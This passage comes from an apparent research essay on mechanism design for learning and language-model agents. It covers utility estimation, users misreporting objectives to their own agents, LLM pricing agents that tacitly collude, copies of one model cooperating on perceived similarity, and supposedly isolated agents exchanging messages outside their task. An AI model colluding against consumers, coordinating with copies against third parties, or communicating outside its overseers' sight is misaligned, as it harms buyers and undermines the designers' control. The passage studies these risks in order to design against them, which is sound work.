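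This feedback would also help the bidder that offered $37 for an object worth $40. A bid of $40 never earns less than a bid of $37, so if the bidder updates its estimates for both bids together, the estimate for $40 cannot fall below the estimate for $37 once it is ahead, even though the two bids usually earn the same.

The designer can provide the necessary information without revealing everything. The paper shows that for every strategy-proof mechanism, the least revealing feedback that still works is a list of the outcomes each agent could have obtained by reporting something else. In an auction for one object, the highest rival bid is enough. In some advertising auctions, Google already tells bidders the minimum bid that would have won.

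In the price-cap sale, the buyer gets this feedback automatically. It sees the price before it decides, so even when it refuses, it knows what it would have gained by accepting. The seller does not get this feedback, so if it sells at 7, it cannot tell whether the buyer would have paid 8. The designer could tell the seller the highest price the buyer would have accepted, but this would reveal the buyer's value, which the buyer might want to hide if the two are likely to trade again.

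The same information may help one kind of agent and hurt another. After an auction, a Q-learner needs to know the price it would have had to pay to win, but describing the rules in terms of that price caused Claude Sonnet 5's worst errors. Designers therefore need to know how the agents learn as well as what they want.

### Which learners can be trusted to drop dominated actions

Whether learning agents become coupled depends partly on timing. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, two Q-learners without memory set prices at the same time for 100,000 rounds, then switched to updating at different times. After the switch, they could no longer synchronise on the high price.

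Whether learned agents avoid dominated strategies also depends on the algorithm. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) summarises work by Abada and Lambin, who found that Q-learners can get stuck on cooperation if their exploration declines too quickly. Actor-critic and REINFORCE did not lead to unusually high prices when copies of the same algorithm competed. Both methods adjust the probability of each action directly, instead of always favouring the action with the highest estimated value.

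Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, identify a broad class of "domination-avoiding" agents, which are guaranteed to almost never take an empirically dominated action once they have played for long enough. An action is empirically dominated if some other action would have earned strictly more in almost every round so far. The class includes several standard learning methods, such as fictitious play, in which an agent responds to the average of the others' past behaviour.

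When all the players in a repeated game are such agents, they eventually almost stop using strictly dominated actions. They then almost stop using actions that are strictly dominated once the others have dropped theirs, and so on. This could make higher-order certainty unnecessary in some mechanisms. With the narrower guarantees for three stag hunters, for example, agent 3 would no longer need second-order certainty. Agent 1 would learn from experience to join, then agent 2, then agent 3, although we cannot tell from the theorem how many rounds this would take.

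The guarantee covers only strict dominance, but strategic simplicity also relies on agents avoiding weakly dominated strategies. A bid of $40 beats a bid of $37 in only about 10 percent of the auctions described above and ties with it in the rest. The lower bid is not empirically dominated, so a domination-avoiding agent could keep making it. A designer can sometimes avoid this gap by making the right choice strictly better, as the guarantee of 1.3 does in the two-player Stag Hunt.

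Q-learners are outside this class. Nisan and Zerah attribute this to foresight. A Q-learner can value an action for the situation it leads to as well as for its immediate reward, so a seller that remembers the last prices may learn that undercutting its rival today starts a price war tomorrow. Foresight cannot be the only cause, because Banchio and Mantegazza also find coupling in a pricing game between Q-learners that have no memory and give no weight to future rewards.

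When coupling leads agents to choose dominated actions, better feedback can correct them, because they are mistaken about their own rewards. Better feedback does not prevent such choices when they come from foresight. An action that is dominated in a single round can be a good choice for an agent that expects to meet the same partner again, so an agent that never errs in one-off tests may still choose it. Nisan and Zerah expect sufficiently clever agents to fall outside their guarantee for this reason.

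## Whether learned agents have objectives that others can form beliefs about

An action is dominated only relative to an objective. In the auction tests, researchers could count the language models' mistakes because they had told the models what to aim for. An agent that meets another outside a test usually has to form its own belief about what the other is trying to achieve. Such a belief is useful only if a utility function describes the other agent reasonably well.

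### Whether a language model's choices fit a utility function

The best-known evidence that learned agents have objectives comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compiled 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. The models had to answer A or B. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked A would count as indifferent.

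They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model chooses the better outcome 84 percent of the time.

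The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The value that larger models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. This matters for strategic simplicity, because an agent without a dominant strategy has to weigh outcomes by their probability and not just rank them.

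The fitted utilities were less accurate at predicting answers to open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time, so forecasts based on these utilities would often have been wrong.

A model also doesn't have to act on its answer to a hypothetical question. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer preference cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Excluding models that strongly favoured the first or second position weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.60. For professional tasks, however, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

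In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the idea that each model has a single utility function. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people whom a runaway car might kill. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Inconsistencies remained significant for every model and task even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

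One proposal is that a model's answers mix several internally consistent rankings. Suppose a model follows the rankings abc, bca and cab, each a third of the time. It then prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each with probability 2/3. No single ranking with independent noise could produce this pattern.

Their statistical test is stricter than it may appear because it assumes that utilities are equally noisy for all options. The model used by Mazeika and colleagues lets the noise differ between outcomes, so it could fail this test without any cycles. The cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices is harder to dismiss. Results also varied between tasks. According to the fitted mixtures, Gemma 4 31B used one ranking for three tasks but the equivalent of about three for jokes, while DeepSeek-R1 14B used nearly five for the car dilemmas.

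A mixture of rankings need not prevent others from forming first-order beliefs. If an agent acts only once, others can treat the mixture as uncertainty about its objective. In the price-cap sale, the seller can treat a buyer that values the object at 5.5 half the time and 8.5 otherwise as a buyer with one fixed value that is equally likely to be either. If an agent acts more than once, its ranking may change between decisions. When it might sign a contract under one ranking and then act under another, its partner also needs to know how often the ranking changes between the two decisions.

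### When the wording, format or persona changes

The choice of prompt can also switch particular preferences on or off, according to *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026). For example, when asked which of two cities, names or numbers it would "put first", the model overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically or numerically. This may just be a sensible reading of the question, but someone who saw only the choices could mistake it for a preference.

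Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found more stability when they asked nine open-weight models to generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. The choice of model affected the results more than the prompt's wording did. Knowing which model an agent runs on may therefore be useful evidence, but beliefs formed about one model may not carry over to another.

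The preferences a model appears to have can depend as much on the answers it is allowed to give as on the question. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both settings, the rank correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions only, which removed weak preferences from its stated ranking. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because so many answers were neutral that the remaining choices gave little basis for a ranking.

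Neutral answers also complicate strategic simplicity, because a single tie can make a mechanism fail Börgers and Li's test. An answer of "depends" is different, because it may mean only that the question left out something relevant.

A change of persona can reverse a model's preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that a model's choices when playing an evil persona were negatively correlated with its choices as a helpful assistant. An agent that knows which model its partner uses, but not what instructions the partner's owner has given it, could therefore be confidently wrong about the partner's objective.

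Most of this evidence concerns preferences that models show when nobody has given them a goal. A deployed agent normally has one, and an instruction to maximise profit may determine most of its choices regardless of those preferences. But instructions do not always replace a model's other tendencies. In the *CoopEval* experiments, Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts even though the researchers had told it to maximise its own points.

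Simple instructions seem to work better than complicated ones. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions, its choices did not reliably move closer to that ranking, and the choices of Claude models moved further away. They cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which similar instructions improved agreement by about 23 percent with three values but only 4 percent with six. An agent may therefore be easier for others to predict if its owner gives it an objective with few parts.

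### Why behaviour alone does not reveal an objective

Even a stable objective may be hard to infer from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function, which plays the role of an objective, and p is a planner, which turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), which many different pairs can produce.

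For example, suppose a buyer always accepts a price of 4. At least two explanations fit:

| What accepting is worth (refusing is worth 0) | How the buyer chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the best option | Accepts |
| −1 | Takes the worst option | Accepts |

The same reinterpretation works for any behaviour, because reversing both the objective and the way of choosing leaves the actions unchanged. The buyer could also be indifferent and accept out of habit. For every objective, some way of choosing would produce the observed behaviour.

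More observation does not solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. A preference for simple explanations does not solve it either. The description of an agent that takes the worst option differs from the description of its opposite by little more than two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple. An explanation that people would find reasonable also has to specify the agent's biases, which probably makes it more complicated than either of the explanations in the table. This last claim is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on measuring simplicity in a reasonable language.

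People nevertheless infer each other's aims all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone. One such assumption is certainty that nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy. It rules out a buyer that always takes the worst option, and it lets the seller infer from a refusal that the buyer values the object at less than the price.

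If agents learn about each other by watching, a strategically simple mechanism relies on the assumption of rationality twice. Agents assume that others are rational when they infer objectives from past actions, and again when they predict future actions from those objectives. Both the inferences and the predictions go wrong if that assumption is false.

The two errors can cancel out. In the earlier price-cap example, the seller's cost is 3.5 and some buyers refuse any price that leaves them a gain of less than 2. Such a buyer with a value of 8.5 accepts 6 and refuses 7, just as a rational buyer with a value of 6.5 would. A seller that assumes these buyers are rational will therefore underestimate each of their values by 2, but it will still ask 6, which is the best price against them.

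But the errors no longer cancel if the buyers stop bargaining hard, perhaps because they will not meet this seller again. The seller still asks 6, although 7 would now be better. A designer who judges the mechanism by the inferred values could make a larger mistake. A buyer who values the object at 5.5 appears to value it at 3.5, which is the seller's cost, so a failed sale to this buyer seems to lose nothing when it really loses 2.

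The seller's objective is harder to infer than the buyer's, because its price also depends on its beliefs about the buyer. If it asks 6, it may be risk-averse with a cost of 3.5, risk-neutral with a cost of 1.5, or risk-neutral with a cost of 3.5 and a mistaken belief that each of the buyer's possible values is 2 lower than it is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which estimates preferences and errors together, notes that strategic settings need a different model because choices there also depend on beliefs. Dominant strategies make objectives easier to infer and games easier to play, provided that the agents recognise them.

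### What other evidence can help

Knowing how an agent works can reveal things about its objective that its behaviour does not. If a bidding program runs a published algorithm on a value that its owner types in, others know how it chooses and are uncertain only about the value. Knowing how a language model was trained reveals less about its objectives. Wang and colleagues found that models tended to choose the shorter version of tedious tasks, although developers often reward them for doing such work. The researchers could not tell where this preference came from because they had no access to versions of the models from before the later stages of training.

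Structured tests can separate an agent's objective from its errors. A tester can first give the agent a known objective and measure how often it chooses badly, then use that error rate to interpret its choices when the objective is unknown. This assumes that the agent makes similar errors in both settings, but it may not. Some models made far more errors when the same auction was described differently. The tests should also use the instructions the agent will have in deployment, because an agent given a different persona may have different preferences.

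A model's internal states can provide evidence that its behaviour does not. Gilg and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict the choices of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B from their internal states when they acted as helpful assistants. It also predicted their choices when they adopted other personas, including an evil one. In Gemma, adjusting the internal signal used for these predictions changed the choices, so the signal helped determine them. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not rule out this approach, because it concerns observers who see only behaviour. But a rival's agent will rarely have access to a model's internal states.

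The simplest source of beliefs about an agent's objective is a statement from its owner, but owners may describe their objectives badly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated 29,347 responses. The ratings were at least as strongly associated with features the survey had not asked about, such as length and formatting, as with rough measures of the qualities it had asked about. Information about individuals improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 for a better model of everyone together.

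### When users gain by misleading their own agents

Users may also deliberately misreport their objectives, even to the agents that act for them. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that this can benefit a user in a repeated second-price auction. Two users each tell a software agent what the object is worth, and the agents then bid against each other many times.

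The agents minimise regret, which is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by always making the single best bid. One method for doing this, multiplicative weights, gives every possible bid a weight. After each auction, the agent adjusts the weights according to what each bid would have earned, then chooses its next bid with probabilities proportional to the weights. The agents cannot bid more than their reported values.

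Suppose the reported values are 1 and 0.5.

1. The agent with the higher value soon learns to bid above 0.5, since it then always wins at a profit.
2. The other agent now loses whatever it bids. All its bids earn 0, so it stops learning.
3. Its bids therefore stay spread out between 0 and 0.5 instead of settling at 0.5.
4. The winner pays the losing bid, which averages about 0.27 in the simulation.

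Bidding 0.5 is still weakly dominant for the losing agent, but the situations in which it would earn more than a lower bid no longer occur. This is the gap in the guarantees for learning agents discussed earlier, and it persists here even though the agents learn what every bid would have earned.

A user with a value of 0.4 faces a rival who reports 0.5. If the user honestly reports 0.4, the user's agent almost always loses. If the user reports 1, the agent wins almost every time at an average price of about 0.27, for a gain of about 0.13 per auction. The agent does its job correctly in both cases. The user gains because the false report changes what the rival's agent learns.

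If the rival's reported value is above a certain threshold, a user who exaggerates still wins but pays more on average than the object is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan show that this threshold is less than twice the user's true value, which here means below 0.8. Although the agents don't need beliefs about each other, the user therefore has to predict what the rival will report, which may depend on what the rival expects the user to report.

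First-price auctions give the opposite result. If the agents rarely use bids that have done badly so far and their behaviour settles down, the agent with the higher reported value wins and pays about the lower reported value. The users are then effectively in a second-price auction, so they have essentially no reason to lie about their values. First-price auctions fail Börgers and Li's test when agents bid directly, so a designer cannot judge the users' incentives by applying the test to the agents' auction alone.

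First-price rules lose their advantage in some auctions. In a version with two advertising slots, one user does best to exaggerate and the other to understate. The seller then gets 11 percent of the total value, compared with 31 percent under honest reports. Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller losses in real advertising auctions, where there are more bidders and their values vary.

*Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) studies a possible fix, replacing the second-price auction in some rounds with another truthful auction. For instance, the seller could occasionally offer the object to one bidder at a random price and treat the bid as the most that bidder will pay. An agent that values the object at 0.5 but bids 0.2 would then miss profitable offers, which would give it a reason to raise its bid. Once it bids 0.5, a rival user who values the object at 0.4 no longer gains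 by exaggerating that value. The drawback is that the object sometimes goes to the wrong bidder in the rounds that use the other auction.

The problem also arises outside auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, prove that a user with a dominant strategy can gain by misreporting whenever committing to a different strategy would lead to a better outcome, provided the user can misreport enough. The following game is similar to one of their examples.

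| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Row plays bottom | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Bottom is dominant for Row, and Column's best response to it is left, so if both users report their payoffs honestly, Row's user gets 2 and Column's user gets 1. But Row's user can tell its agent that top always gives a payoff of 5. The agent then learns to play top, Column's agent responds with right, and the users get 3 and 4. Misreporting works here like a public first move, and both users benefit.

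Misreporting can also leave both users worse off. In another example, two firms each have a production cost of 1/2 per unit and sell at a price of 1 minus their combined output. If both tell their agents the truth, each earns about 0.028. If only one firm understates its cost, claiming 3/8, its agent produces more, the other agent cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to about 0.031. When both firms misreport strategically, each claims a cost of 2/5 and earns only 0.020.

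Others can predict an agent's actions from the objective its user gave it, even if that isn't the user's real objective. But they need to know the real objective to judge whether the outcome is good and to predict what the user will report next time. A designer who considers only what the agents are maximising may therefore overlook the game between their users over what to report.

### When separate developers build in different beliefs

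Separately built agents may start with different beliefs about one another, even if each has a clear objective and reports it honestly. Some AI safety researchers use the term "prior selection problem" for the task of making these initial beliefs compatible. Strategic simplicity doesn't require agents to hold the same beliefs, but it doesn't guarantee a good result if their beliefs differ.

In the Stag Hunt with a public first move, for example, the first agent hunts stag only if it is at least about 55 percent sure that the second wants to match. Suppose two agents both want to match, but each relies on its own developer's data about how many agents do. One developer's estimate is half, and the other's is 90 percent. If the agent with the lower estimate moves first, it hunts hare and both get 0. If the other agent moves first, both hunt stag and get 1. The outcome depends on the first agent's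 belief, although both agents act sensibly and the game passes the test.

Strategic simplicity limits the damage a wrong belief can do. Where there is a local dictator, that agent's belief may be wrong, but it cannot conflict with another agent's belief as it could in other games.

Such a clash can be serious when one agent threatens another. Suppose the target loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threatener follows through. The target should give in if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the threatener is committed to following through. A committed threatener gains 2 if the target gives in and loses 5 if it has to carry out the threat.

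Suppose the threatener assumes that the target puts this chance at 30 percent, but the target's developer has set it at 10 percent. The threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and they lose 5 and 10. If both had used the same probability and known this, the threatener could have predicted the refusal and would not have made the threat. This game is not strategically simple, because the threatener relies on a second-order belief, which is its belief about what the target thinks of it.

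Developers could reduce the risk by agreeing on how their agents turn shared evidence into probabilities, at least for dangerous encounters. Averaging the agents' own reported estimates would be less reliable, because an agent being threatened has a reason to understate how credible it finds the threat. For the Stag Hunt, the designer could publish how often second movers have hunted stag after the first mover did, so that both developers start from the same figures.

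## When agents interact outside the rules

Börgers and Li assume in their test that a mechanism describes the whole interaction, so the agents choose once, an outcome follows, and they have no other way to affect each other. Real agents may trade again later, run on the same model or find a way to exchange messages. Any of these can make higher-order beliefs matter again in a mechanism that passes the test.

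### Selling to the same buyer twice

In the price-cap sale, the buyer's value is one of ten equally likely numbers from 1.5 to 10.5, the cap is 8 and the seller's cost is 3.5. A one-off buyer accepts any price below its value, so the seller asks 7. Now suppose the seller will have an identical object to sell tomorrow, and the same buyer will value it just as highly.

Suppose also that the seller still expects the buyer to accept any price below the buyer's value. If the buyer accepts 7 today, the seller concludes that the buyer's value is at least 7.5 and asks 7 again tomorrow. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the buyer's value is at most 6.5, and the seller's best price tomorrow is 5. A buyer with a value of 8.5 that foresees this can gain 1.5 each day by accepting, for a total of 3, or gain 3.5 by refusing today and paying 5 tomorrow.

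At a price of 7, a buyer with value v gains 2(v − 7) by accepting twice and v − 5 by refusing first. It therefore refuses if v is below 9, that is, if accepting would gain it less than 2 today. The same rule holds at prices of 6 and 8. The share of buyers that accept a price t then falls from (11 − t)/10 to (9 − t)/10.

| Price today | Seller's profit today if buyers accept any gain | Seller's profit today if buyers hold out |
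|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 0.45 |

As with the hard-bargaining buyer described earlier, the best price for today's sale drops from 7 to 6. If the seller thinks there is a probability h that the buyer will hold out regardless of how much it values the item, asking 7 earns 1.40 − 0.70h today and asking 6 earns 1.25 − 0.50h. The seller should therefore ask 6 only if h is above 75 percent.

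The seller's first-order belief does not determine h. Holding out makes sense only if the buyer thinks a refusal will lower tomorrow's price. A buyer with a value of 8.5 that expects the seller to ask 7 again regardless gains 3 by accepting both days and only 1.5 by refusing today and accepting tomorrow. The buyer's choice depends on what it thinks the seller will infer about its value, which is a second-order belief, so the seller needs a belief about that belief.

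More careful reasoning does not always tell the buyer whether to accept a price. Suppose the seller opens at 8 and the buyer's value is 9.5. If the seller expects such buyers to accept, it will take a refusal as a sign of a lower value and ask 6 the next day, so the buyer should refuse. If the seller expects them to refuse, its best price after a refusal is 7. The buyer then gains 2.5 by refusing and 3 by accepting 8 on both days, so it should accept, and each further step of reasoning reverses its choice again.

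### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Competing sellers face a similar problem, because each has to guess how its rival will react to a price cut. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) paired two pricing agents based on GPT-4 in a simulated market for two similar products. In each of 300 periods, both agents set a price after seeing both sellers' recent prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written to themselves. They were told to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they should cooperate, and could communicate only through their prices.

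The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. The first stressed that the agent should not undermine its profits, and the second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the one-shot equilibrium with both versions. With the first, total profits came close to what a single owner of both firms could earn. The researchers report in the August 2026 version of the paper that their findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

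To test whether fear of a price war contributed, Fish and colleagues returned to early periods of these runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set prices higher by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The researchers also deleted the agent's other notes in both cases, but this alone cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

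An agent that fears a price war has a belief about how its rival would respond to its price, which the rival's objective alone does not determine. The agents followed each other's prices weakly. When the rival's last price was higher by 1, the agent's next price was higher by about 0.10 with the instructions that stressed profit and 0.02 with those that mentioned undercutting. This is consistent with agents rewarding and punishing each other, but correlations this weak could have other causes. High prices alone are not evidence that agents reason about each other, since even Q-learners without memory can become coupled in ways that raise prices.

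Economists call such behaviour tacit collusion when the sellers have no explicit agreement. It can take forms other than high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several goods to produce and divided the markets between them, much like the simulated advertisers that learned to stay out of each other's keyword auctions.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller gets every customer. One-shot competition in this market pushes prices almost down to cost, and most ordinary learning algorithms end up charging similar prices. After ten million rounds, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, but two UCB learners paired together kept their prices near the maximum.

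Whether language models kept prices high depended on how the researchers set them up. When both agents saw a full record of both sellers' prices and chose a price every round, they kept prices high and left consumers with 15 percent of the available surplus. When both agents saw only summaries of their own results and chose a probability for each possible price every 25 or 50 rounds, they moved towards competitive prices and left consumers with 95 percent.

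The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used. They scored prices on a scale from 0, the one-shot equilibrium, to 1, the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit. Having the agents choose probabilities left prices at the monopoly level, but hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the score. With all the restrictions together, the score fell to 0.13. Each setting had only five runs, and some varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size.

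The agents' notes changed along with the prices. With full histories and visible rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of the notes discussed the rival, for example by considering how to avoid a price war. The share fell to 3 to 6 percent with summaries and hidden prices. Such notes may not reveal what drives a model's choices.

Hiding prices from an agent does not always keep the market competitive. In one 300-round run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could not see its rival's prices with one that could. The agent that could see prices kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, compared with a maximum of 0.36 and a competitive level of about 0.13 or less. The agent that could not see prices took 71 percent of the profit.

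### Copies of one model

Two agents that run on the same model may make the same choice for reasons unrelated to their objectives. An agent that knows this may treat its own choice as evidence about its partner's.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both agents get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does. But if an agent thinks its partner will match its choice with probability s and otherwise defect, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2s and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better when s is above one half.

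Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. The agent should cooperate under evidential decision theory, because its choice is evidence about what its partner will do, but defect under causal decision theory, because its choice does not affect what its partner does.

Börgers and Li allow an agent to believe that the other agents' choices are correlated with one another, but not with its own. The agent uses one forecast, μ̂ᵢ, to evaluate all its strategies, whereas evidential reasoning requires a separate forecast for each:

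- Standard expected utility of sᵢ: Σ μ̂ᵢ(s₋ᵢ) uᵢ(g(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ))
- Evidential expected utility of sᵢ: Σ P(s₋ᵢ | sᵢ) uᵢ(g(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ))

Here s₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' strategies, g gives the outcome, and each sum runs over every combination of those strategies.

An agent that reasons evidentially may reject a dominant strategy. Suppose two copies of a model are the only bidders in a second-price auction. Each values the object at $40 and knows that the other does too, and a coin toss breaks ties. If both bid $40, the winner pays $40 and gains nothing. A copy that expects the other to match its bid does better to bid zero, since it then has an even chance of getting the object for free, for an expected gain of $20. The seller gets nothing. Bidding $40 is dominant because no other bid does better against any fixed rival bid, but this copy expects its rival's bid to match whatever it bids.

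To see whether language models reason this way, Kundu and colleagues gave nine of them a score from 0 to 100 percent that supposedly measured how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, and told them that their partner would see it too. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With the scores, six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent.

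The other three models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the score was 80 percent, but it stopped cooperating at higher scores. The researchers took only ten samples for each setting.

The calculation above predicts some of these results. If mutual cooperation gives each agent 5 or 10 instead of 2, and a lone defector still gets 1 more than that, the threshold falls to 20 or 10 percent, respectively. In these versions, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 cooperated almost every time once the score reached 10 to 30 percent.

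However, the models paid little attention to where the score came from. In another experiment, the researchers told five models that the score came from a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas or expert exam questions. Two of the ten tests were controls that recorded only die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these random scores, but still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. Gemini and Claude responded to random scores much as they did to the other scores. A false claim of similarity could therefore be enough to exploit them.

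The researchers also calculated real scores from the models' answers. The models earned an average of 1.73 points with scores based on moral questions and 1.02, close to mutual defection, with scores based on a difficult exam. When the models instead judged how similar their partner was from its exam answers and reasoning, the average rose to 1.62. They considered themselves much more alike than their answers suggested.

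A well-founded score does not by itself justify cooperation, because a partner may answer most questions as the agent does but reason differently about this game. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, defects at every score. Copies can also differ from each other, as the GPT-5.2 agents did in the cat-and-dog game.

Correlated choices also matter to an agent that is not itself a copy. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models may be vulnerable to the same inputs. Correlated errors can help. In the Stag Hunt for three with two full guarantees, the error rate that agent 3 can tolerate in its partners rises from about 26 percent to about 45 percent if they always err together, because two simultaneous errors do no more harm than one. Correlation is more dangerous when agents are supposed to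 catch each other's mistakes. If three checkers each miss a problem 10 percent of the time, all three will miss it in one case in a thousand if their errors are independent, but in one case in ten if they are copies that always fail together.

### Messages and side payments

Agents may also communicate in ways the designer did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages outside their assigned task. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models could communicate other than through their prices and did so to collude.

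Under some mechanisms, messages alone do not change what traders should do. With a posted price, each trader should agree if the price is good enough, whatever the other has said. But with a price cap, a buyer that can write to the seller beforehand might claim that its value is only 5.5. The buyer now needs second-order beliefs to decide what to write, because the best claim depends on how the seller will interpret it, and the seller has to consider why the buyer made it. Once the buyer sees the price, its choice is still easy.

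Side payments can undermine even dominant strategies. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value the object at $40 and $35. If both bid truthfully, the bidder with the higher value gains $5. If it pays its rival to bid zero, the auction price falls to zero, so any side payment below $35 leaves both bidders better off. They still have to agree on the amount, and each would like to know how little the other would accept. This is a bargaining problem like the double auction, so higher-order beliefs matter again.

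### Closing the game again

In the repeated sale, the designer can require the seller to set one price for both days. Refusing today then cannot lower tomorrow's price, so the buyer accepts any price below its value. The seller asks 7 and expects to earn 2.80 over the two days. If it instead opened at 7 and adapted to buyers that hold out, it would ask 8 after an acceptance and 6 after a refusal, and would expect to earn only 2.35. The fixed price hurts a buyer with a value of 6.5, which would otherwise have bought the object for 6 on the second day, and prevents the seller from adjusting if its own costs change.

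A platform could instead hide the buyers' identities, so that the seller cannot recognize a returning buyer who refused earlier. But this would also prevent agents from building trust through repeated dealings, and repetition considerably improved cooperation among language models in *CoopEval*.

A platform can restrict what competing sellers' pricing agents see, and the agents' owners may not lose much as a result. Across 2,000 rounds against four ordinary learning algorithms, agents that saw only summaries of their own results earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profits, mostly by undercutting. But many online shops display their prices publicly, so a platform may not be able to hide them.

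Hiding prices also conflicts with the remedy for coupled Q-learners, which is to tell them what their other actions would have earned. In a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, that information reveals the rival's price. A delayed summary of what each price would have earned might work for both kinds of agent, but a designer would need to test it.

Competition from a different kind of agent can also bring prices down. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model that kept its price high with a learning algorithm called coin betting, which priced slightly below the model and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the model stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Adding more sellers of the same kind may not lower prices. In single runs, the market price was 0.26 with three language-model agents and stayed at the maximum of 0.36 with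 four.

To keep copies from basing their choices on similarity, a designer can avoid mentioning it. Withholding the similarity score is not enough, since Gemini, Grok and Qwen still cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Requiring different models may not be enough either, since Kundu and colleagues found similarities of 62 to 99 percent among the models they compared, leaving aside the scores based on exam answers.

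The designer may also want some of the cooperation that similarity makes possible. In the two-player Stag Hunt, an agent that reasons evidentially would hunt stag if it were more than 55 percent sure its partner would match its choice, even if it expected the partner to hunt hare otherwise. The same reasoning leads copies of an agent to bid zero in an auction. Tewolde lists as an open problem whether mechanisms can encourage beneficial cooperation without also helping agents collude against third parties.

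To prevent unwanted messages, a designer must isolate the agents and monitor whether they stay isolated, which may also block useful communication. If the designer can prevent side payments but not messages, a posted price is safer than a price cap because messages do not affect it. However, the designer then loses the extra trades that the cap makes possible.

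## Auditing a system for reliance on higher-order beliefs

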